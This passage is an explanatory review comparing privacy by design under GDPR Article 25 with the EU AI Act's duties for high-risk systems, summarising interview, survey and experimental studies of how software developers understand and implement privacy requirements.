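# Turning AI oversight rules into machine-learning engineering: lessons from privacy by design

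## What is privacy by design, and why compare it with AI oversight rules?

Privacy by design is the principle that people who build a system should include privacy protection from the start rather than add it later. It applies to software, hardware and the business practices around them. For example, the developers of an app that records runners' routes can publish every route on a public map unless users turn this off, or they can keep routes private until a user decides to share one. Both versions can have the same privacy policy, but only the second protects users who never open the settings.

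Privacy regulators developed privacy by design in the 1990s and 2000s, and in 2016 the European Union made a version of it law in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires companies to build risk management, automatic logging and human oversight into AI systems that could seriously harm people. Those duties do not apply yet, so there is little evidence on how engineers carry them out. Researchers have about two decades of such evidence for privacy by design.

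### From privacy-enhancing technologies to seven principles

The engineering behind privacy by design came before the name. In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority, the Registratiekamer, and the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, published a joint report on "privacy-enhancing technologies", technical mechanisms that protect personal information. Peter Hustinx, who later became European Data Protection Supervisor, traced the origins of privacy by design to that report. Its second volume, the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), described an "identity protector", a component between a person and the rest of an information system that lets most of the system use a pseudonym instead of the person's name.

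Ann Cavoukian, for many years Ontario's commissioner, widened this from particular tools to a way of running an organisation. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, dates the concept to the 1990s. The seven "foundational principles" that made it famous came later. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, gives August 2009 for the first version and January 2011 for a revision. The guide that Cavoukian issued from the commissioner's office explains them roughly as follows:

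1. Proactive, not reactive: prevent invasions of privacy before they happen, and do not rely on remedies afterwards.
2. Privacy as the default setting: a person who does nothing keeps their privacy.
3. Privacy embedded into design: protection is part of the system's core functions.
4. Full functionality: look for designs that serve privacy and other aims, such as security, together.
5. End-to-end security: protect data from collection until destruction.
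6. Visibility and transparency: let outsiders verify that the system does what its owner promises.
7. Respect for user privacy: put the individual's interests first, with clear notice and usable options.

These are aims, with little detail on how to achieve them. The fourth helps developers least, because the guide treats most trade-offs as unnecessary, and a developer who faces a real one still has to choose. But Cavoukian offered the guide as a framework from which others could develop more detailed criteria, including for audits.

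Regulators quickly took up the principles. In Jerusalem in October 2010, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners adopted its *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010), which called the concept an essential component of privacy protection and invited authorities to work it into their countries' laws. Two years later, according to Cavoukian, the US Federal Trade Commission made it one of three recommended practices for protecting privacy online.

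The European Court of Human Rights had by then reached a similar position without using the term. In *I v Finland*, a 2008 case that Bygrave recounts, a woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her medical file at a public hospital. Finnish law offered compensation for unlawful disclosure, but she could hardly enforce that right because the hospital's system did not keep a full log of who had consulted the records, which left her without the evidence to prove her suspicion. The Court held unanimously that compensation was not enough and that the state owed her "practical and effective protection" against such access in the first place.

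### How Article 25 made it law

Before the GDPR, the EU's 1995 data protection directive called for technical measures at the design stage, mainly for security, and a German statute called for organisations to design systems that process as little personal data as possible. Article 25 of the GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), which has applied since 25 May 2018, goes further.

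The article's first paragraph applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put data protection principles into effect, both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. The paragraph's examples are pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) for the measures and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs) for the principles. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing and the risk to people.

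Under the second paragraph, the controller may by default process only the data necessary for each purpose. This limit covers how much data it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see them. Under the third paragraph, a controller may use an approved certificate as part of its proof of compliance.

Bygrave reads the first paragraph as largely about process and the second as more concerned with results. To check compliance with the second, an inspector can install the running app and see whether routes are private on the first day. To check compliance with the first, the inspector has to judge whether the app's maker took "appropriate" measures, given the cost and the risk.

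The final text puts the duty on controllers and lets them take cost into account. Parliament's draft would have extended the duty to processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf), excluded cost as a consideration and made data protection by design a condition of public tenders. Only the preamble addresses companies that make the products, which "should be encouraged" to keep the principles in mind. A clinic that buys appointment software is therefore responsible under Article 25 for a design that the vendor may have chosen years before. The clinic can demand better from its suppliers, but Bygrave doubted that controllers would have the market power to get it.

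He also thought that the article's language was vague, that there were few incentives to comply, and that the article was unclear to the people who build systems. He wrote this in 2017, before Article 25 applied, so it was a prediction based on the legal text. He acknowledged that a statute cannot also serve as an engineering manual and that detailed guidance has to come from elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not adopt the final version of its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* until 20 October 2020, more than two years after the duty began to apply.

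### The machine-learning pipeline and the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and reserves its strictest design duties for those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit-scoring systems as examples.

Engineers build such a system by having a computer fit a model, which is a mathematical function, to examples, rather than by writing its decision rules line by line. The steps involved are called the machine-learning pipeline. Suppose that a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applications. The first step is data collection, in which the company gathers many thousands of past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them, removes duplicates and converts the CVs into a form that a computer can process. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal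 numbers until its scores come close to those past decisions. In evaluation, the team tests the model on applications held back from training. It measures how often the model ranks a suitable candidate low, and it may check whether this happens more often to women or to older applicants. If the results satisfy the team, the last step is release, in which the company builds the model into a product, decides how the scores will appear on screen and sells the tool to, say, a supermarket chain.

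In the operation stage, the chain's recruiters see ranked lists and decide whom to invite. Meanwhile, somebody has to monitor the system for errors and complaints. They also have to watch for changes in the applications, which engineers call drift, because a model that learned from old CVs can go wrong once most applicants write theirs with a chatbot. When performance drops, the company collects newer data and moves to the last stage, retraining. This starts the cycle again, and the new version may behave differently from the one that passed the evaluation.

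Under the Act, the software company is the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

The Act's design duties apply at different points of this chain. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 9* requires a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. *Article 12* requires that the system can record events automatically, so people can trace how it worked. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including by overriding its output and stopping it.

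For the CV tool, risk management would apply to every stage from data collection to retraining. Human oversight depends on choices that the provider makes before release and that affect the recruiter afterwards. Logging mainly concerns operation, but it also involves earlier stages. *Record-keeping*, an online guide for engineers, ties Article 12 to practices such as data versioning, in which a team gives each dataset a unique identifier so that it can later trace which data a faulty model was trained on. The guide also notes that the Act does not specify which data to record.

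None of these duties binds anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

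Under the amended timetable, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I), such as medical devices. A system on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

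### Why the two laws bear comparison

Both laws set goals in open-ended words. The GDPR requires "appropriate" measures. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after all safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who decides this. Article 14 requires providers to equip human overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". Developers must decide what each of these phrases means for their product before they can turn it into a software test.

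In both cases, the law leaves the choice of method to the company. Legislators did this because techniques change faster than statutes and a hospital's records differ from a shop's. But it means that somebody inside the company has to turn the legal duty into a specification, turn the specification into code, and test that the code does what the duty requires. For example, one rule says that a company may keep personal data no longer than necessary. A lawyer and a product manager might settle on twelve months. A developer then writes a job that deletes older records every night, and a tester looks for a record thirteen months old in the main database and the backups. The developer can't write the job until the lawyer names a number, and if the tester forgets the backups, the company still breaks the rule even though the job runs every night without an error.

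Most of the people who do this work are engineers without legal training. Bygrave compared the legal language of Article 25 to encryption because people outside the field cannot read it. He also described the engineering community as self-centred and rather closed to outside values. That claim is harsher and needs evidence from developers themselves.

The AI Act differs from the GDPR in some respects, such as by placing design duties directly on the provider, and a trained model is harder to specify than a database. Still, privacy by design is the closest precedent with a long research record.

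### What kinds of evidence there are

That record is mostly interviews, surveys, programming experiments and action research. Researchers can use these methods to answer different questions, as the deletion rule can illustrate.

Interviews can reveal why developers keep old records in a database, including reasons the researcher had not thought of. For example, a developer may explain that another team needs the records for sales forecasts, or that nobody set a deadline for deleting them. Interviews are weaker evidence of how common each reason is, because most studies include at most a few dozen people, all volunteers. What developers say about their work may also differ from what is in their code, particularly when the subject is legal compliance.

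Surveys collect answers to fixed questions from hundreds of people or more, so researchers can use them to estimate how common a belief or practice is, if the respondents resemble developers in general. Like interviews, surveys rely on self-report. They also miss whatever the questionnaire leaves out. For example, a developer who ticks "we delete data on time" may never have thought about backups.

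In a programming experiment, researchers give participants a coding task, randomly choose who also receives, for example, an explicit instruction to respect privacy law, and compare the code the groups write. Because the groups are chosen at random, a clear difference between them is good evidence that the instruction caused it. However, the setting is less realistic than a workplace. Participants are often students or freelancers who work alone for a few hours on a small program, without the old code, deadlines and sales colleagues that shape a real product. An experiment can therefore show that developers fail to write compliant code even under simple conditions, but not how a company of five hundred people would have handled the same rule.

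In action research, the researchers join a team inside a company, help it with a practical problem such as introducing the deletion rule, and record what happens over weeks or months. They can follow a requirement from the lawyer's memo to the running system and see where it stalls, which the other methods rarely allow. But they usually study one organisation or a handful, all willing to let researchers in. Their help also changes the result, so if the team succeeds, it is hard to say whether it would have managed without them.

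## How did developers understand what privacy law asked of them?

Many of the developers whom researchers questioned between 2013 and 2023 thought of privacy mainly as security, meaning keeping intruders away from data. Fewer knew the duties that concern a company's own conduct, such as collecting little data and deleting it on time. Many also considered privacy a job for managers, lawyers or a separate team. The earliest of these interviews took place before the GDPR existed, so developers' views before and after it can be roughly compared.

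### Privacy as protection from hackers

*Privacy by designers* (Hadar, Hasson and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 27 developers who design software systems, held from March 2013 to February 2014, when the GDPR was still a draft. The developers averaged twelve years of experience and worked mostly in telecommunications and business software, with a few in health care and other fields. The researchers asked them to define informational privacy and compared their answers with the "fair information practice principles", a set of rules that American and European privacy law broadly share.

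Most participants defined privacy in terms of data security and often mentioned passwords, hackers and leaks. About half said that a company should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. Few mentioned consent, only one mentioned data minimisation, and none mentioned a person's right to have wrong data corrected. Hadar and colleagues concluded that the security vocabulary limited the developers' idea of privacy mainly to threats from outside the organisation.

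An app can keep personal data secure and still collect more than it needs. Suppose the makers of a running app copy every user's phone contacts to their servers, in case they later add a feature for finding friends. The developers encrypt the contacts, let only two administrators open them and log every query. The app passes a security test, and no hacker ever gets in. But the company now holds the names and numbers of people who have never heard of the app, for a feature that does not exist. Encryption does not stop the company from using the list for advertising next year. Data minimisation would have required the developers to leave the contacts on the phone.

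The developers' tools were similarly narrow. Hadar and colleagues asked the 27 developers to describe a privacy solution they had built or designed, and 11 could not name one. The other 16 described one each. Six of these solutions were security measures, seven relied on the system's operators to follow a policy, and only three protected privacy through the structure of the system, so that even the operators could not violate it. All 27 developers used encryption. One acknowledged that the company ought to delete obsolete data but said it never did.

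Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022) adapted the same interview guide several years later for *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*. Between August 2020 and January 2021 they interviewed 30 practitioners from 29 companies in nine countries, most of them in Sri Lanka, Brazil and Australia. Eighteen of the 30 still described privacy as keeping data secure and undisclosed. When the interviewers asked directly how privacy differs from security, eight said privacy goes further, for example by giving people choices about their data.

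Iwaya and colleagues also noticed that participants' practice could be broader than the definitions they gave. An on-the-spot definition is therefore an imperfect guide to what someone builds. Thirteen participants, for example, had worked on ways for users to give consent, and ten said they tried to avoid collecting data they did not need.

### Principles without techniques

A design task is closer to real work than a request for a definition. In *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) asked 36 developers to design a web application where patients pay to consult doctors. The instructions told them to treat privacy as a requirement, but also suggested that the application could earn money by sharing data with insurers and hospitals. Each developer listed the data to collect, diagrammed the data flows and the database, and then answered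 questions about the work.

The most common difficulty, reported by 14 of the 36 developers, was not being able to tell whether they had handled privacy correctly. Twelve had trouble turning a privacy principle into a technique. Ten thought privacy conflicted with what the application had to do, and seven said they did not know the principles. Six relied on personal opinions that contradicted good practice, such as the view that deleting data after a set period is unimportant.

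Senarath and Arachchilage compared the developers' designs with what the developers said about them. Ten participants said they had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could harm people's privacy, but only two had done so successfully, and both had previous training. Another participant claimed to have followed privacy by design but had left users' contact details unencrypted. These developers may well have been sincere, since the principles included no instructions for checking their work.

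In *I'm all Ears!*, Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021) used a similar health application to ask developers about each of six GDPR principles. They invited 50 developers, interviewed 22 and analysed the answers of 20. Almost all could name techniques for keeping data confidential and intact, such as encryption. But nine had no idea how to implement storage limitation, the rule against keeping data longer than necessary. Eight could not say how to implement purpose limitation, which restricts new uses of data, and six had no technique for keeping data accurate. Sixteen said they lacked guidelines. One complained that the laws state what developers should do without explaining how.

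The difference between the principles is understandable, because a developer can download an encryption library, but somebody has to choose a storage period before a developer can implement a deletion rule like the twelve-month one.

Alhazmi and Arachchilage also reported that 17 of the 20 participants were unfamiliar with the GDPR. This is weak evidence about developers in Europe, because only three participants came from there, and all three knew the law. They still had difficulty implementing some of its principles.

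### Whose job is privacy?

Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 developers in 2013–14. Seventeen said that dealing with privacy was not their responsibility, six said it was, and four gave no clear answer. One of the 17 said they would pass a privacy concern to the system's owner, the security department or a manager. Ten of the 20 developers interviewed by Alhazmi and Arachchilage thought privacy was a separate team's responsibility.

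Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, looked for the reasons behind such answers. They interviewed four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups, all met at a conference on new computing technologies, for about seven and a half hours in total. They sorted the interviewees' 243 comments about privacy by topic, and more than three quarters were negative, sceptical or pessimistic. The journal received the manuscript in June 2017, before the GDPR applied.

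Two of the six engineers said they felt responsible for privacy, but both contradicted this elsewhere in their interviews. Others assigned responsibility to users, colleagues or the company that would eventually run the code. Thirteen of the 15 comments about autonomy described little or none. Five of the six engineers considered privacy a legal matter that the law had to settle before engineers could usefully work on it, and one described explaining technical points to a company lawyer as "a nightmare". Six interviews are too few to show how common these views were.

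However, Bednar and colleagues also recount a much larger study from 2011, in which Szekely interviewed twelve IT professionals and surveyed 1,076 in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most respondents thought they were not responsible for whether the systems they built or ran were legal, and assigned that responsibility to management or clients. Most also said they would object to a privacy decision they disagreed with, but carry it out anyway.

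That last answer suggests that the employer matters a great deal. Hadar and colleagues used the term "organisational privacy climate" for employees' shared sense of which privacy behaviour their organisation rewards, supports and expects. Ten of their participants described a favourable climate, with clear rules or a person in charge of privacy. The other 17 felt that their employers expected habits that conflicted with privacy, often against the company's own written policy. One had sometimes wondered whether collecting certain data was legal, but dropped the matter when told to. Another worked for a company that wrote a rule for checking callers' identities only after it had disclosed a man's call records to his wife and faced a lawsuit.

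Hadar and colleagues concluded from this that the climate almost entirely determined what developers did, regardless of the law, the official policy or their own values. The interviews alone cannot support so strong a claim, because developers who neglected privacy had a reason to blame their employers. But developers at different companies independently described the same gap between policy and practice, so the climate probably had some effect.

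Iwaya and colleagues found more favourable conditions. Eighteen of their 30 participants spoke positively about the climate at work, and 13 spoke negatively, saying for example that managers knew little about privacy or that customers saw it as an extra cost. Twenty-four had started a discussion about privacy at work. Thirteen considered privacy the responsibility of the whole organisation, and eight expressed a personal sense of duty. Only two said they lacked the power to make changes, though one participant had resigned because they could not fix the company's systems.

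### Differences between roles

Most of these studies focused on people who design or write software. Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*, surveyed people in other team roles as well. In early 2023 they recruited 362 people in 23 countries through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The sample contained 198 software designers and developers, 70 managers and administrators, 54 specialists in information security or privacy, and 40 testers.

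Almost half of the managers and the specialists defined privacy in terms of disclosure, or who learns the information. Developers and testers more often spoke of who has access to it. These ideas overlap, but the difference could cause misunderstandings. For example, a product manager who asks for "privacy" may want assurance that customer data will not reach a partner company, while the developer may think that adding a password to the database is enough.

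The testers knew the least about the law. Sixty-five per cent were at least somewhat familiar with the GDPR, compared with 77 per cent of all respondents. Most testers (85 per cent) had taught themselves what they knew about privacy regulations, and they relied heavily on legal and security colleagues. The percentages are rough because the sample included only 40 testers, but the finding matters because testers would check whether a deletion job also covers the backups.

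About 46 per cent of the developers surveyed said they knew of privacy by design, and 57 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of all the developers, had used it. Prybylo and colleagues asked developers which privacy technologies they used. Of those who named any, 70 per cent mentioned encryption and fewer than 10 per cent mentioned anonymisation or pseudonyms.

### Has understanding improved?

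Developers now appear to know more about privacy law, but many still confuse privacy with security. Iwaya and colleagues showed their participants the list of ten privacy measures that Hadar and colleagues had used seven years earlier. More of Iwaya's participants than Hadar's had regularly deleted personal data, anonymised data or split data between databases. Iwaya and colleagues said privacy laws had been a good influence on developers and companies.

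The comparison is suggestive at best, because most of the earlier participants came from Israel and designed systems at a high level, while the later group came from other countries and did a wider range of jobs. Some of the progress is also weaker than it looks. Sixteen participants used "anonymisation" to describe methods that can leave people identifiable. Half of them replaced names with codes and the other half only removed identifying details. Companies that deleted data usually did so to save storage costs.

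Two more recent studies also report mixed results. For *Implementing GDPR*, published by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, Zhang, Ebbers and Martin (2024) interviewed nine experts from seven companies six years after the GDPR began to apply. They found that companies had become more cautious with personal data, because of regulation and because customers and the market demanded it, but did not collect less of it. This is disappointing for data minimisation, although a company that collects less about each customer could still collect as much in total if it gains customers.

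*The Perspective of Agile Software Developers on Data Privacy* (Peixoto, Gorschek and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 109 practitioners of agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. It found more formal training and better organised support than earlier studies had, but practitioners still confused privacy with security and relied on informal practices. Training seems to have reached more people without correcting the misunderstanding that Hadar and colleagues documented a decade earlier.

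### Did developers lack knowledge, responsibility or authority?

Developers may fail to build in privacy because they do not know how, do not see it as their job, or lack the authority to do it. These causes need different remedies. A course helps a developer who does not know how to delete records from backups, but not one whose manager refuses to allow time for it.

Alongside their interviews, Bednar and colleagues report a survey of 124 engineers. Twice as many said that they lacked the autonomy to build in privacy controls (52 per cent) as thought that they lacked the knowledge to implement privacy (26 per cent). Thirty-seven per cent did not feel responsible for privacy, and 38 per cent worked for employers that had no clear expectation of it or discouraged it. Only 22 per cent believed that time would not be a problem.

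The figure for knowledge is probably too low, because the engineers assessed themselves. In Senarath and Arachchilage's design task, eight of the ten people who thought they had completed an impact assessment had not done it properly. Someone who equates privacy with encryption, and knows encryption well, will also report having enough knowledge.

Studies disagree about how much authority developers had. Only two of the 30 people Iwaya and colleagues interviewed said they lacked decision power. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A developer on a small team can raise a concern and influence the discussion but still be unable to delay a release until the team fixes the problem. Iwaya and colleagues also observed that the solution often depended on superiors or a dedicated team.

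The evidence is weakest for lack of felt responsibility as a separate cause. In the survey of 124 engineers, those in management positions felt significantly more responsible than the rest, so the feeling depends partly on authority. Although 40 per cent of the engineers did not enjoy privacy engineering, only about one in ten considered it useless. The developers who said that privacy was not their responsibility also had some legal basis for saying so, because Article 25 binds the controller, which then has to assign the work to someone and give them the time and authority to do it.

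The volunteers in these studies may also differ from other developers. Senarath and Arachchilage sent 6,000 invitations to find their 36 participants. The survey of 124 engineers used a conference mailing list, and more than half of the respondents worked in research. Prybylo and colleagues had to tell people in advance that their survey was about privacy. People who agree to spend an hour discussing privacy probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the typical developer may know less than these participants did. It is harder to say whether volunteers have more or less authority than other developers.

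The evidence best supports the view that developers often did not know how to turn a privacy principle into working software, and that many also lacked the authority to put privacy ahead of other demands. To test whether better knowledge alone would have helped, researchers later ran a programming experiment in which some developers could consult a privacy expert.

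## Did developers write compliant code when told to, or when given an expert?

Developers mostly did not write compliant code in a study by Stefan Horstmann and seven colleagues, who gave 30 professionals three programming tasks each. Only 11 of the 90 submissions fully complied with the GDPR. A written instruction to respect privacy slightly increased the number of fully compliant submissions, and access to a privacy expert increased it further, but even with the expert, fewer than a quarter fully complied.

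The researchers ran the experiment, published as *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), to find out whether developers fail at privacy because they lack knowledge or because they lack support. *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues, 2024) had used interviews to map a communication gap between developers and privacy experts, which gave some reason to suspect a lack of support. If that gap were the main problem, developers who could message an expert while they worked should have written much better code than the rest.

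### Three groups and a health app

Each participant spent about five hours programming parts of a health app. Ten developers received the tasks with no mention of privacy, another ten received the same tasks with a written privacy instruction, and the last ten received the instruction and could also chat with a privacy expert. Afterwards the researchers interviewed them all about what they had done and why.

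The tasks were to let users delete their accounts, build a search function for doctors and send advertising e-mails. For each task, a developer could write a program that had every requested feature and still broke the GDPR. Horstmann and colleagues therefore judged compliance separately from whether the program worked.

### Deleting an account, and its backup

Suppose a patient taps "delete my account" in an app. The obvious solution is to remove the patient's record from the app's main database. The patient can then no longer log in, and a tester who repeats the steps sees nothing wrong. But the patient's name and health details are still in the backup, a second copy of the data kept in case the main database fails, so the deleted account will come back if the company restores the backup.

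For a fully compliant solution, the deletion had to reach the backup too. This takes little extra code once the developer has thought of it. The hard part is thinking of it, because nothing in the app's visible behaviour reveals the second copy. (A machine-learning team has more copies to consider, in its training data and possibly in the model.)

Companies also find this difficult. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about deletion in backups, according to the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Many organisations had no procedure for it and waited until the old backup expired or a newer one replaced it. Others said they could not change part of a backup because they had to preserve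 it as a whole. A few replaced the person's data with random characters, which leaves the backup's structure intact.

The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, since a company may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. In that case, the company should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. For the health app, a developer could store the internal number of each deleted account in a separate list. After a restoration, a program would delete the listed accounts again before the app went back online. To test this, a colleague would delete a sample patient, restore last week's backup on a test server and search for that patient.

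This standard is looser than the one in the experiment, where data left in the backup counted against the solution, so a developer could lose marks for a design that a regulator might accept. That doesn't make the researchers too strict, because a developer who has never thought about the backup will not keep a list of deletions either. The example mainly shows how much a developer has to decide. In 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply, the EDPB was still considering guidance on how to erase data from backups in practice and how quickly companies must do it.

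### The search function and the e-mails

A basic search function displays every patient record that matches the name a doctor types. It works, and a doctor might even like it because it finds everyone, but under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, the app should disclose only what the doctor needs for the purpose at hand. A dermatologist looking up a patient's next appointment does not need the psychiatric history of another patient with the same surname. To comply, the developer has to limit the results, for instance by checking who is treating whom and leaving out fields the search does not require. Not all of these limits can be specified in the task description, so the developer has to ask somebody or make a judgement.

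The quickest way to send the advertising e-mails is to loop through the user table and write to every address. But patients gave their addresses to use a health service, so advertising to them conflicts with the purpose limitation principle. A compliant program sends advertising only to people who have agreed to receive it, so the app has to record consent and check it before each message. If the app has never asked users for consent, the developer also has to add the question to the registration page, with "no" as the default, and let users change their answer later. This privacy work can easily take longer than writing the e-mail function.

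### What the developers submitted

In their abstract, Horstmann and colleagues give two sets of figures that appear to conflict. They count 79 of the 90 submissions as non-compliant, which leaves 11. They also count 3, 6 and 8 compliant "attempts" in the three groups, each out of 30, which makes 17. (The 30 here is the number of submissions, because ten people did three tasks each.)

The six extra attempts met some of a task's privacy demands but missed others. The researchers counted them both as attempts and among the 79 failures.

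| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | All attempts | Remaining submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| Written instruction | 3 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Instruction and expert | 7 | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 17 | 73 |

The 79 also include tasks that participants did not finish, so not all of them produced a complete program that a company could have released. Some participants ran out of time or got stuck, and their code might or might not have become compliant if they had finished.

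The expert looks more useful when measured by full compliance than by attempts. The group with the expert made eight attempts, seven of them fully compliant, while the group with the instruction alone made six, three of them fully compliant. The expert may have helped developers who had already noticed a privacy problem to solve it properly, but done less to make the others notice. The numbers are too small to establish this, but it would fit the arrangement, in which developers had to start the conversation with the expert.

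Compliance also varied by task. The search function had the best results, with six fully compliant and three partly compliant submissions out of 30. Account deletion had three fully compliant and three partly compliant. Only two people submitted a compliant solution for the advertising e-mails, and neither program worked. At most nine of the 90 submissions were therefore both compliant and functional, a low number for tasks that many app developers will meet in an ordinary year.

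### Why the expert did not help more

The simplest reason is that only four of the ten participants with access to the expert explicitly asked whether their solution was compliant. Most participants had little confidence in their solutions, and all reported serious difficulty with requirements such as purpose limitation, consent or data minimisation, so confidence does not explain why the others didn't ask. Participants also rarely searched the internet for help.

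Some participants worried about being a burden, and the paper's title is an apology for being one. This worry may be stronger in a real company, where the expert is a lawyer with other work and the developer will meet them again. In a later review of this experiment and the earlier interviews, the research team wrote that developers sometimes saw contact with legal professionals as adversarial.

The order in which people worked also mattered. Participants generally tried to get the function running first, then made it secure, and turned to privacy last, if there was time. This order is reasonable when privacy is an extra feature, but in these tasks privacy often affects the basic design. A developer who builds the e-mail function first and asks about consent in the fifth hour may find that the database has nowhere to store it. Fixing that means rewriting finished code, which gives the developer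 a reason not to ask about consent at all.

Participants also relied on existing implementations, a common programming practice that usually saves effort and prevents mistakes. But if whoever wrote a standard function for deleting a user did not think about backups, a copy of it won't handle them either. The priority participants gave to security matches the interviews by Hadar and colleagues. A developer who equates privacy with security can password-protect the doctors' search page and believe that this satisfies the privacy instruction.

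All of this limits how much an on-call expert can help. Developers must suspect a problem before they can ask a good question, so a developer who has forgotten about a backup won't ask about it. The developers who know least about privacy are also the least likely to suspect a problem.

### What the experiment can establish about cause

Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of a written instruction. Comparing the second and third tests the effect of having an expert available, but not the effect of expert advice, because participants chose whether to ask. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested in privacy to begin with, so we can't tell from the experiment how good the code would have been if the expert had reviewed every solution unasked. A fourth group whose code was all reviewed this way would have helped to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a reluctance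 to seek it.

Ten people per group is also very few. If all the submissions were independent and the groups did not really differ, a gap as wide as seven fully compliant submissions against one would still appear by chance about 5 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts. For the gap between the expert group and the instruction group, seven against three, the figure is about 30 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater, because each person contributed three submissions and someone who takes privacy seriously in one task will probably do so in the next. Horstmann and colleagues presented the work as a qualitative study, and the interviews are at least as informative as the differences between the groups.

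The overall failure rate is much firmer evidence than those differences, but it could still overstate or understate how often companies release non-compliant code. The participants had restricted outside help, whereas a company may have code reviewers, testers and a data protection officer who catch the forgotten backup before release. But the participants also didn't have to deal with the old code and commercial pressure of a real workplace.

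In the interviews and surveys, many engineers said they lacked the authority to build in privacy. In the experiment, no manager forbade anyone to delete a backup or ask patients for consent, and two of the groups had a written instruction that gave them good reason to do so. Most submissions from those two groups still failed. A lack of authority therefore can't fully explain these failures, although it may well make compliance harder at work.

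The participants were German, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Most participants in Alhazmi and Arachchilage's interviews did not know the GDPR, but that is a much less plausible excuse for German professionals in the 2020s, who had worked under the regulation for years.

### Would a search engine or ChatGPT have helped?

The experiment restricted outside help, but a follow-up study by much of the same team examined how developers manage with the sources they use at work. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 software professionals from 17 countries through the freelance website Upwork. The invitation did not mention privacy, so the study probably attracted fewer privacy enthusiasts than most of the earlier ones.

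Participants read a description of a fitness app and wrote down privacy problems and possible remedies. The task required no programming. With the help of a data protection lawyer, the researchers had put problems into the description, such as a missing storage period and the reuse of workout data for advertising. Each participant first worked for ten minutes using only their own knowledge, then ten minutes with the web and ten with ChatGPT. The order of the last two varied.

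On average, participants added 5.2 points from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT average is inflated because some participants pasted whole answers into their documents, and one added 74 points this way. The median participant added 4.5 points with ChatGPT, slightly fewer than the five from their own knowledge. ChatGPT mostly gave general good practice and often missed problems specific to the app unless asked about them. For example, 24 replies criticised the missing storage period, but only six mentioned the sharing of location data. The participants used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence of what an assistant could find today. The need for a good question may persist, since it also limited the human expert.

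Horstmann, Hong and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and found that, regardless of the quality of the source, many did not write down privacy issues they had discussed. Nineteen people talked about the risks of sending data across borders, but only nine included them in their documents. Eighteen suggested a storage period and 12 wrote it down. Twenty-one discussed the reuse of personal data for advertising and recommendations, but only one recorded it as a problem. The developers had no manager to stop them and no deadline beyond the ten minutes, yet a colleague who received only the document would not have learned of the issues they left out.

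## Where did privacy requirements get lost between lawyers and code?

In a company, an executive usually sets a privacy policy, a lawyer or other specialist turns it into requirements for a product, and a team leader passes these on to a developer, who implements them. Researchers who interviewed people in these jobs found that requirements lost content or urgency at each step. Often nobody checked whether the finished software met the original requirement.

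### Did policy at the top reach the engineers?

*Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2015) gives an encouraging account, based on interviews with chief privacy officers in the United States and several European countries. According to the summary in *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), the American officers said they treated the law as a minimum, saw themselves as stewards of customers' data and wanted to keep customers' trust. The most successful had direct access to the chief executive and the board. Some companies also placed privacy staff inside business units, where they could spot problems early, or required a privacy review at set points in the design process.

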